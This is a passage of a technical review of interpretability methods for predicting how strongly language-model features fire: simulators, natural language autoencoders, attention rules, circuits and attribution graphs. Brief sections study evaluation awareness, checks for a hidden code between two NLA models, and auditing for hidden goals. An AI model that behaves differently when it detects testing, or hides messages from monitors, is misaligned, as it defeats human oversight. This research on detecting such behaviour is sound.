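| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The trained writer scores 0.04 or 0.06 higher than the expert. Switching to the trained simulator adds more than 0.2 to the score of the same descriptions, even though it is much smaller. This is good evidence that earlier scores were low partly because of the simulator.

However, some of the gain may have little to do with the descriptions. The simulator was trained on thousands of activation patterns from the same model, so it could have learned how often and how strongly neurons typically fire on such passages. Choi and colleagues warn that it could also learn links between wording and activations that would mean nothing to a person.

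The scores don't separate finding the active tokens from estimating their strength. For each neuron, 20 of the 25 test passages are the ones on which it fires most strongly, so the test includes little of its weaker firing. The writer's descriptions also scored lower when the researchers gave it the value of every token, as Bills and colleagues had done, than when they only marked the strongly active tokens. They suspect the numbers made the text harder to follow. Transluce has since published a trained simulator for feature descriptions. It also predicts a value for each token and uses correlation as its score.

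*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe features without passages, which saves the work of collecting them. The method adds a feature's decoder direction to the model's internal vectors and fine-tunes the later layers to produce the feature's description. With the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the best results came from layer 16, where the output agreed with Neuronpedia's description for 52% of new features whose existing descriptions had passed a quality check. The method can't be expected to help predict how strongly a feature fires, because the model never receives activation values and is trained to imitate descriptions that lack them.

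### Weighted sums of concepts

For neurons in image classifiers, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* automatically produces descriptions with a numerical weight for each concept, much like the rewritten bridge description.

The paper argues that an explanation should cover a neuron's whole range of activations. To test this on ResNet-50, the researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 15 images out of 50,000 that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. A description based on a handful of the strongest examples therefore leaves out most of the neuron's effect.

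To build an explanation, the method first estimates the probability that each of several thousand concepts is present in each image. These estimates come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. A regression then chooses up to ten concepts and the weights that best predict the neuron's value:

predicted value = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

One neuron's explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If an image has probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for these concepts, the three terms add up to 4.0. The neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A weighted sum can express that difference in strength, whereas earlier methods missed the response to dog-like animals.

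| Explanation of each ResNet-50 neuron | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| One concept (best earlier method) | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, concepts from labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, concepts from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

Unlike the near misses, this method deals with strength, because the regression fits the weights to the neuron's actual values. But the comparison changes the number of concepts and the weights at the same time, and it includes images on which the neuron is barely active, so it doesn't show how much the weights alone help.

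The inputs also give only the probability that a concept is present, not how much of it there is. A photograph full of skiers and one with a single distant skier may both have a probability near 1. If the neuron responds more strongly to the crowd, the weighted sum cannot predict the difference unless another concept captures it.

### Putting a whole activation vector into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same overall shape as an SAE, but its middle layer is text instead of a list of feature values. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbaliser, receives an activation vector in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes four or five short snippets about it. The second, the activation reconstructor, turns this text back into a vector. It contains only the layers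 up to the one the original vector came from.

Starting with unmodified copies of the model doesn't work, because the verbaliser has never received such a vector as input and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore use a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads text that breaks off at a random point and summarises what a language model might be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the vector at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vector from the summary.

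The two models then train together without the summaries. At each step, the verbaliser writes several texts about a vector h, and the reconstructor turns each one into an estimate ĥ. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write texts that lead to a small squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce the same distance. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting from its original writing style. Without the warm start, the text became garbled in some early runs even as the reconstructions improved.

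The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation vector, and the double bars stand for length. If always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.24, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises this considerably. The table gives the final values. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a replication on a small open model, quotes two of them from Anthropic.

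| Model under study | Final FVE |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Between 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Anthropic) | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (replication with a fifth of the documents) | 0.70 |

A higher FVE doesn't necessarily mean more informative text. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the NLAs for the two Haiku models, but its text did best on four of five tests of whether it revealed known facts about the input or the model's behaviour. Differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret.

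### Describing one vector or predicting many

Feature descriptions and NLA texts have different uses, so an FVE of 0.7 can't be compared directly with the weaker results for descriptions. A description has to predict a feature's values on inputs its writer has never seen. An NLA receives one vector and writes up to about 500 tokens about it, then writes a new text for the next vector. To use an NLA to find a feature's value on a new passage, someone would first have to run the model and extract the vector, and the SAE's encoder could then compute the value exactly.

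An NLA's text could still help with predictions if it revealed how the model would behave on other inputs. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on Qwen3 8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They gave the model 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the right answer, followed by one with the square on a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, another language model used the NLA's text to judge whether the square was the cause. The researchers could check this judgment because they had also run the last question without the square.

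Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes to the NLA's design didn't help either. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. If so, more training would not get that information into the text.

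### What happens to the magnitudes

An NLA's text need not preserve the strength of any particular feature, even for the vector it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every vector to a length of 1 to keep training stable. The vectors (3, 1) and (6, 2) point in the same direction, so the verbaliser receives the same input for both. Yet the feature from the earlier example, with w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −1, has a value of 2 on the first and 5 on the second. This matters in practice because, as *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes, the lengths of activation vectors vary considerably between positions in a text. Recording the length separately would solve this problem, but it would add a number to the description.

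FVE also gives little weight to any single feature. Suppose a vector is the sum of 50 features that contribute equally and are at right angles to one another, and the average vector is close to zero. Leaving one feature out of the reconstruction produces an error of 2% of the vector's squared length, and including it at half its true strength produces an error of only 0.5%. An FVE of 0.7 allows an error of 30%, the same as leaving out 15 of the 50 features. An NLA could therefore score well and still get a feature's strength badly wrong.

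In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's text at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. When the added vector was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although this worked only about half of the time. The text determined the direction of the added vector, but the researchers chose its size. When they instead replaced the activation with the vector from the edited text, keeping the activation's original length, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a different layer.

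Tests of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, gave a similar result. NLA texts mentioned testing more often when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and generally less often when they made the prompts more realistic. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the frequency of these mentions only to compare conditions, not to measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

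In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao trained a similar pair of models to describe how a vector changes between the start and end of a network. Joint training raised the FVE from 0.12 to 0.50. In a check of 100 texts, 48 were right about which possible next tokens the network had made more or less likely, and only 20 of those also plausibly predicted what came next. The texts often correctly indicated that a date was coming but gave the wrong date. They sometimes named a token as promoted when its score had fallen, so even the sign of a change could be wrong. The model under study was a version of Qwen2.5 with only 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

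### Invented details

NLA texts often include false statements about the passage that produced the vector. A text about Korean historical records, for example, might name a source that the passage never mentions. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, claims from the NLA for Opus 4.6 are accurate 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities, and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They recommend reading the texts for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which are more likely to be true.

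The replication's researchers tested how much the text's accuracy matters for reconstruction. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5 7B in the usual way and another with a warm start on deliberately false summaries written by Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in the resulting texts.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
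| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct vectors almost equally well, although nearly everything the second one writes is false. In the normal NLA, accuracy fell while reconstruction improved. This is possibly because much of the useful information is in the part of the text about the final token, which Claude usually quoted correctly even in its false summaries. An NLA trained only on that part reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims may also contain clues, for example by staying close to the passage's theme.

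These results come from a small model with limited training data, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. Training can also remove irrelevant material. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary in the warm start, the verbaliser dropped it within 100 steps because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. That reason for dropping a sentence doesn't apply to a false claim that helps with reconstruction.

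### Identifying a vector without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the problem would remain even if the reconstruction were excellent. Suppose a text makes two claims, that a vector responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, so the second could be false or missing without affecting the score. If the second claim does raise the score, it does so because its wording moves the reconstructed vector closer to the original, which a false claim could also do.

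Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that truth helps reconstruction somewhat. The trend was noisy, though, and deleting false claims related to the passage did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as evidence that reconstruction depends on closeness to the passage. The test covered only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

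The developers' main reply is to treat NLA texts as hypotheses and check them by other means. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's texts kept referring to Russian well before the model switched languages. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. They also checked for a private code between the two models by paraphrasing the texts, translating them into French and shuffling their order. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the texts' ordinary meaning.

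Šekrst and Geld accept this way of working but think it fails where it is most needed, such as in finding a hidden goal in a deployed model, because there is no known answer to check against. They also criticise the public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for promising to turn "Claude's thoughts into text", which readers may take as a guarantee that the text is true. They propose listing claims that identify a vector separately from claims about what it does, and marking the latter as hypotheses until an intervention confirms them. To test a claim, researchers could edit it and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, they could add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the model behaves as the edited claim implies.

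*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes another check, which compares the original reconstructor's score with an independent reconstructor's. The paper also evaluates claims one at a time, using artificial stories and marketplace scenarios where the researchers know what each vector contains.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the false claims. After normal training, they added 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded true statements about the passage and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts they had artificially added to the activations. When they used this reward throughout training, the texts became vague and hedged, since claiming less is one way to avoid errors.

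They also found that NLA texts can contain useful information that is otherwise hard to get from the model. Qwen3 8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language or age group from NLA texts about a document than from the document itself. But with longer training, scores for identifying a book's historical period and for revealing the method behind a mathematical answer rose at first, then fell while reconstruction kept improving. The verbaliser probably replaced this information with details more useful for reconstruction.

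Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs, call them "a powerful complement to existing interpretability techniques" and find them especially useful for generating hypotheses during an audit. But they say the main practical difficulties include telling real claims from invented ones, the effort of reading the texts, and the computation needed to produce them. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each vector, so they consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

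## Can a feature's value be worked out from the computation that produces it?

Someone who writes a description from passages has to guess why one activation is stronger than another. The model's weights determine exactly which inputs raise or lower a feature's value, and by how much. But those inputs are also numbers inside the model, so the calculation helps a reader predict the value only if someone can restate it in terms of things the reader can find in the text.

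### A value as a sum over earlier tokens

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried this for the attention steps of GPT-2 small. An attention step consists of several heads, each with its own weights. The researchers trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on the output of every head. To break down what each head receives, they used an existing SAE with 24,576 features. They could then write the value of an output feature as

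value = max(0, Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ × fⱼ(i) × vⱼ)

Here αᵢ is the share of the head's attention that goes to token i, and fⱼ(i) is the value of input feature j at that token. The weight vⱼ measures how much input feature j promotes the output feature. It depends on the head and the two SAEs but not on the text. The formula leaves out whatever the input SAE fails to reconstruct.

One of their output features fires on "then" when "If" came earlier in the sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, the head gives "If" 60% of its attention, the input feature for "If" has a value of 5 there, and that feature's fixed weight is 0.6. The contribution from "If" is 0.6 × 5 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the other tokens contribute nothing, the output feature's value is also 1.8.

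The attention shares also come from input features. For each earlier token, the head computes a score by adding up pairs of features, one on the current token (the query) and one on the earlier token (the key). Each pair contributes the product of the two values and another fixed weight. The head then turns the scores s into shares that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Because the attention shares have a fixed total, a high score for one token reduces the shares of the others. A word unrelated to "If" or "then" can therefore lower the value of the "If … then" feature.

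### Patterns, absences and counts

Friedman and colleagues derive readable rules from this formula. Under a skip-gram rule, a feature fires when one token follows another at any distance, as when "then" follows "If". Some features need a list of such rules. The rules for one feature about cars pair "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" with a later "sober", "cruise" or "seat".

In an absence rule, a certain earlier token suppresses the feature. One feature fires on "com" at the end of web addresses, where the head attends from "com" back to "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, it attracts more attention than "://" does. The fixed weight for "twitter" is only slightly negative (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://"), so "twitter" seems to suppress the feature mainly by diverting attention from "://".

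The table shows such a case with invented numbers. The score is 2 for "://", 2.5 for each "twitter" and 0 for each of five other tokens. "://" would contribute 3 if it received all of the attention, and "twitter" would contribute −0.2 if it did.

| Copies of "twitter" | Share of attention on "://" | Activation value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
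| 4 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The web address and the best short description of the feature are the same in every row, but the feature's value falls by almost 90%. With an encoder constant of −1, a single "twitter" would reduce the feature's value to zero.

In a counting rule, the value depends on how often a token occurs. Another feature in the first layer tends to have higher values when the word "games" has appeared several times. An attention head can count occurrences if it gives most of its attention to a fixed token, such as the first one in the text, and each occurrence of the word draws a little attention away from that token. Suppose that, before normalization, the fixed token has a weight of 9 and each "games" has a weight of 1. The word's total share of attention is then 1/10 (0.10) for one occurrence, 2/11 (0.18) for two and 3/12 (0.25) for three.

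Examples of strong activations rarely show that a feature depends on a token being absent or on how many times it occurs. A passage with "twitter" in it is unlikely to be among the strongest examples of the web-address feature, so a reader of those examples has no reason to mention the word. Even among all passages that contain a feature's skip-gram pattern, only 5% to 25% also contain a suppressing token. The examples for the counting feature do contain "games", but the obvious description is the word itself. To notice that repetition matters, a reader would have to compare the feature's values on passages with one, two and three occurrences.

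### The rules on GPT-2 small

With 24,576 input features, each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of query and key features. Friedman and colleagues first narrowed these to 10,000 by taking the 100 key features with the largest fixed weights and the 100 query features that attend to each most strongly. They then ranked the pairs, either by their weights alone or by how much each pair affected the output feature on a small set of texts. Ranking by effect found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but precision was somewhat lower.

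About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. Features in later layers had lower F1 scores and needed more rules. This may be because the input SAE breaks the vectors down into features that don't suit the head's calculation.

The formula can produce a number, but the researchers reduced the predicted and true values to yes or no before comparing them, so the test scored only whether each feature fired. The positive cases were the passages with the highest activations, and the negative cases were random passages where the feature did not fire. Friedman and colleagues point out that this approach discards potentially meaningful information and, like other tests with random inactive passages, favours recall over precision. A perfect score for a rule for "If … then" would not show whether its values were right, or how it did on passages where the feature fires weakly.

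Absence rules were common. The researchers looked for input features that attract more attention than a rule's own key feature and have a negative fixed weight. They found at least one for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer, and for a larger share in later layers. These counts are based on the weights, so they measure whether a token could suppress a feature, not how often it does. For the first layer, the researchers also tested the effect directly by adding one to four copies of the suppressing token to the start of passages that matched the rule. On average, the output feature's value fell further with each copy, as the table shows.

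Rules with only the positive patterns would miss this effect, and so would most descriptions in words.

The rules also simplify the attention scores by treating a pair of features as sufficient, whatever else is active on the two tokens. A real score adds up many pairs, some of them about position, so an "If" far back in the text may get less attention than a recent one. Predicting the feature's value would require all the pairs that matter and their weights.

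### A bracket counter that depends on length

The formula becomes much simpler when a head attends equally to every token. Each share is then 1/n for a text of n tokens, and the output is an average. Gao and colleagues found such a head in one of the weight-sparse transformers they trained at OpenAI in 2025. The circuits in these transformers also worked in many cases with two-valued units.

The model's task is to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit has seven units and four connections. First, an opening bracket activates a detector. Next, an attention head averages the detector's activation over all tokens so far and writes the result to channel 1249 of the residual stream. A second head then promotes the double bracket if this average exceeds a threshold.

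If the detector is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the channel's value is the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. Two opening brackets give 0.25 in 8 tokens and 0.05 in 40 tokens. The threshold of 0.2 in the table is invented.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Value | Model closes with | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | One bracket | Yes |
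| Short nested list | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | Two brackets | Yes |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket | No |
| Flat list after a comment with two unmatched brackets | 3 | 12 | 0.25 | Two brackets | No |

The researchers call the channel "nesting depth", which is the obvious label. The short flat list has a higher value than the long nested one, but someone who had only this label would predict the opposite. The label leaves out the division by length, which would not be obvious from any collection of short passages.

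The researchers used the circuit to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. The failures followed the value of channel 1249 and occurred in the complete model as well as in the isolated circuit. Dense models of similar ability, with no restriction on their weights, also failed on long lists. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets, as the circuit implied.

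These cases are a fair test of the explanation because nobody had used them to find it. But they test which bracket the model chooses and which way the value moves, not the exact value at each token. Dense models fail in a similar way, which suggests that they may contain the same circuit but doesn't prove it.

### Features tuned to a range

A feature's strength can depend on a measurable quantity without rising as that quantity rises. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. They removed all line breaks from varied prose, inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged each feature's value at every character count.

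Ten features had smooth curves, each with a single peak. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Features for later positions covered wider ranges, and for most character counts two features were active together. The table uses invented triangular curves to show how such curves give feature values, which are scaled to each feature's maximum.

| Characters in the line so far | Feature for 35–55 | Feature for 45–65 |
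|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 45 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 55 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.5 |

A reader who counts the characters can look up either feature's value. But a single feature's value isn't enough to work out the count, because 0.5 on the first feature could mean 40 characters or 50. This may help explain why Paulo and Belrose found no clear evidence of features that measure degree in a regular way. When a feature has a peak, its weak activations come from both sides of it, so a weaker activation doesn't consistently mean that the text has less of something.

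The curves are averages, so they don't give the exact value on each token. The researchers also trained small classifiers to read the character count from the model's activations, and these were typically off by about five characters. In the invented example, a shift of five characters turns a value of 1 into 0.5. Some features also depend on a second quantity. Three features cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one fires at any line width, another fires more strongly on wide lines, and the third fires more strongly near the end of the line.

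Gurnee and colleagues traced the count to the attention heads that produce it. Roughly, each head multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average token length in characters, and corrects for longer or shorter tokens. Ten tokens give an estimate of 40 characters before the correction. Each head covers only part of the range. Together, five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers for 97%.

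Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in the output of a common tool for comparing versions of code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, these heads attended to both it and the last line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Still, curves measured on prose would probably give wrong values for text that contains certain code symbols. The curves depend on those symbols being absent, which is another condition that examples don't show.

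The features' roles were hard to recognise without this analysis. Gurnee and colleagues had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but they could not tell how the features differed by browsing examples, only by using the artificially wrapped text. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with public SAEs. It describes features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B that peak at particular positions in the line, including one near 62 characters and one near 69. Their automatic descriptions often sounded plausible but left out this role.

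A curve over a measured quantity has most of the parts that a numerical explanation needs, but researchers have to guess the right quantity before they can draw it. Gurnee and colleagues first searched the model's activations directly and made little progress, because they didn't yet know to separate the current character count from the line width. They consider the approach straightforward for known continuous quantities and much harder for complex concepts.

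### One value on one prompt

Attribution graphs are designed to show, without such a guess, which earlier features produce each feature's value on a particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced these graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced the feedforward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and of a smaller 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to all later layers.

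For one prompt, they record the attention shares and hold them fixed, along with the factors by which the model rescales its vectors. What remains between two features is multiplication by a constant. Before the threshold, a feature's value h is

h = Σₛ aₛ × wₛ

where aₛ is the value of an earlier feature and wₛ is its total weight on this prompt, added up over every path through the residual stream and the fixed attention. The sum also includes contributions from the tokens themselves and from "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

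Suppose a feature promotes the answer "basketball" after a question about Michael Jordan's sport. In this invented example, a "Michael Jordan" feature with a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2, a "sport" feature with a value of 3 and a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.6, and the error nodes contribute −0.3. The total is 2.3. If this is above the threshold, it is the "basketball" feature's value, and more than three quarters of it comes from "Michael Jordan".

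This fully accounts for the feature's value on one prompt, but it doesn't predict the value on another. A second prompt has different feature values, attention shares and rescaling factors, which can only be filled in by running the model again. By then, the encoder could compute the value directly. The graph is useful mainly because it suggests which changes to the text would raise or lower the value.

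Ameisen and colleagues tried to find general rules using the part of each weight that runs directly through the residual stream, because this part is the same for every prompt. Most of these connections were hard to interpret. Because millions of features are represented in the same vectors, many pairs have large weights even though they never fire together. Reweighting the connections by how often the features fire together made them easier to interpret, but the result depends heavily on the texts used to measure that frequency.

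The method worked better on a small, closed set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's value in a grid, with one number on each axis. The grid fully describes the feature on these inputs, including how strongly it fires. For example, one feature fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

The calculation also explains why such features exist. Before the threshold, the value of a feature that combines the two numbers directly is one amount for the first number plus another for the second. It follows that

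h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If the feature fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step without also firing on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model needs intermediate features for particular combinations of digits.

Even here, the researchers made mistakes when they wrote descriptions from ordinary examples. They at first labelled the feature for 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually followed in the examples. They also struggled to distinguish features that respond to approximate sums with different degrees of precision. They ask how much worse such mistakes must be for "dozens of gradations of refusal features", for which nobody can draw a grid.

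Holding attention fixed leaves out the part of the calculation that produces absence rules. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because of the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, much as Friedman and colleagues do. Here, features on the second "Aunt" interact with features for names of aunts and uncles on "Sally". When the researchers weakened those features on "Sally", the model predicted other common names for aunts.

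This explains a token's score but doesn't automatically explain its share of the attention, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues say they still have to find important suppressing effects by hand. Their version accounts for attention, but it also replaces the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream, so the feedforward layers no longer contribute by simple multiplication and the exact sum no longer holds.

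### What such an explanation costs

In all of these methods, the inputs to a calculation also need explaining. In the first layer, the inputs correspond to tokens, so an "if … then" rule is complete. In later layers, they are features whose values someone has to work out from still earlier features. Suppose every feature needs 100 rules, each with two input features. Explaining one feature's 200 inputs then takes up to 20,000 more rules, and one layer further down the number could reach 4 million. Many features would share inputs, so the real numbers would be lower, but still far too large for a description that people can read.

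The alternative is to stop early and label each input feature. But then a reader has to predict the values of those inputs from their labels, which is the problem the calculation was meant to solve.

Some features depend directly on particular tokens. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) described transcoder features from weights alone, then kept only the tokens that activated the feature without any context. For token-dependent features, these descriptions did at least as well as those from existing methods. Many features depend on context, though, and no list of tokens describes those reliably. That fits Liu and Deng's finding that features in Llama 3.1 8B rarely have coherent input tokens after the first third of the network. Even for token-dependent features, a list of tokens indicates only when the feature fires, so predicting how strongly it fires would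 also require measured values.

Errors accumulate when a feature's value is predicted in stages. Suppose a rule accounts for 80% of the variance in a feature when its inputs are exact. If equally good rules predict those inputs, and the losses multiply, two stages account for 64% of the variance and three for 51%. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders left an average reconstruction error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. When they ran the 18-layer model entirely on transcoder features, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. The original model answered these prompts correctly but without great confidence, so the match on easy text would be higher.

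Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the original model and the replacement model that their graphs describe, and found that the replacement predicted the direction of the effects better than their size. One layer later, the effects in the two models were reasonably similar. In later layers, they still pointed in largely the same direction, but the predicted size could be badly wrong, and larger transcoders made this worse. The researchers suspect the fixed rescaling factors are responsible. They also say that their labels for features are usually "much too coarse to account for their precise activation profiles". In small transformers, what was left unexplained similarly weakened the compact proofs of accuracy.

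The most complete explanations come from favourable cases. Weight-sparse transformers take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to study closely because the circuits for them looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day to trace. Even in the bracket counter, the main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, most of which play no part in this task. The researchers doubt that they could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an ordinary production model, but the clearest results from studying it concern characters and digits, which a program can count.

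An explanation found on one prompt may also not apply to another. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks and five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example were selected in at least half of the examples. Whole attention heads and feedforward layers recurred much more often, but removing those selected for one task damaged performance on other tasks about as much as on that task.

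The study's preliminary results suggest that using sparse features instead of neurons doesn't solve the problem. This evidence is indirect, because the study concerns a model's answers rather than the value of a single feature. A feature may have a more regular cause than an answer, as the "If … then" feature seems to. Researchers could test this by tracing the same feature on many prompts and checking whether the same inputs, with similar weights, account for its value each time.
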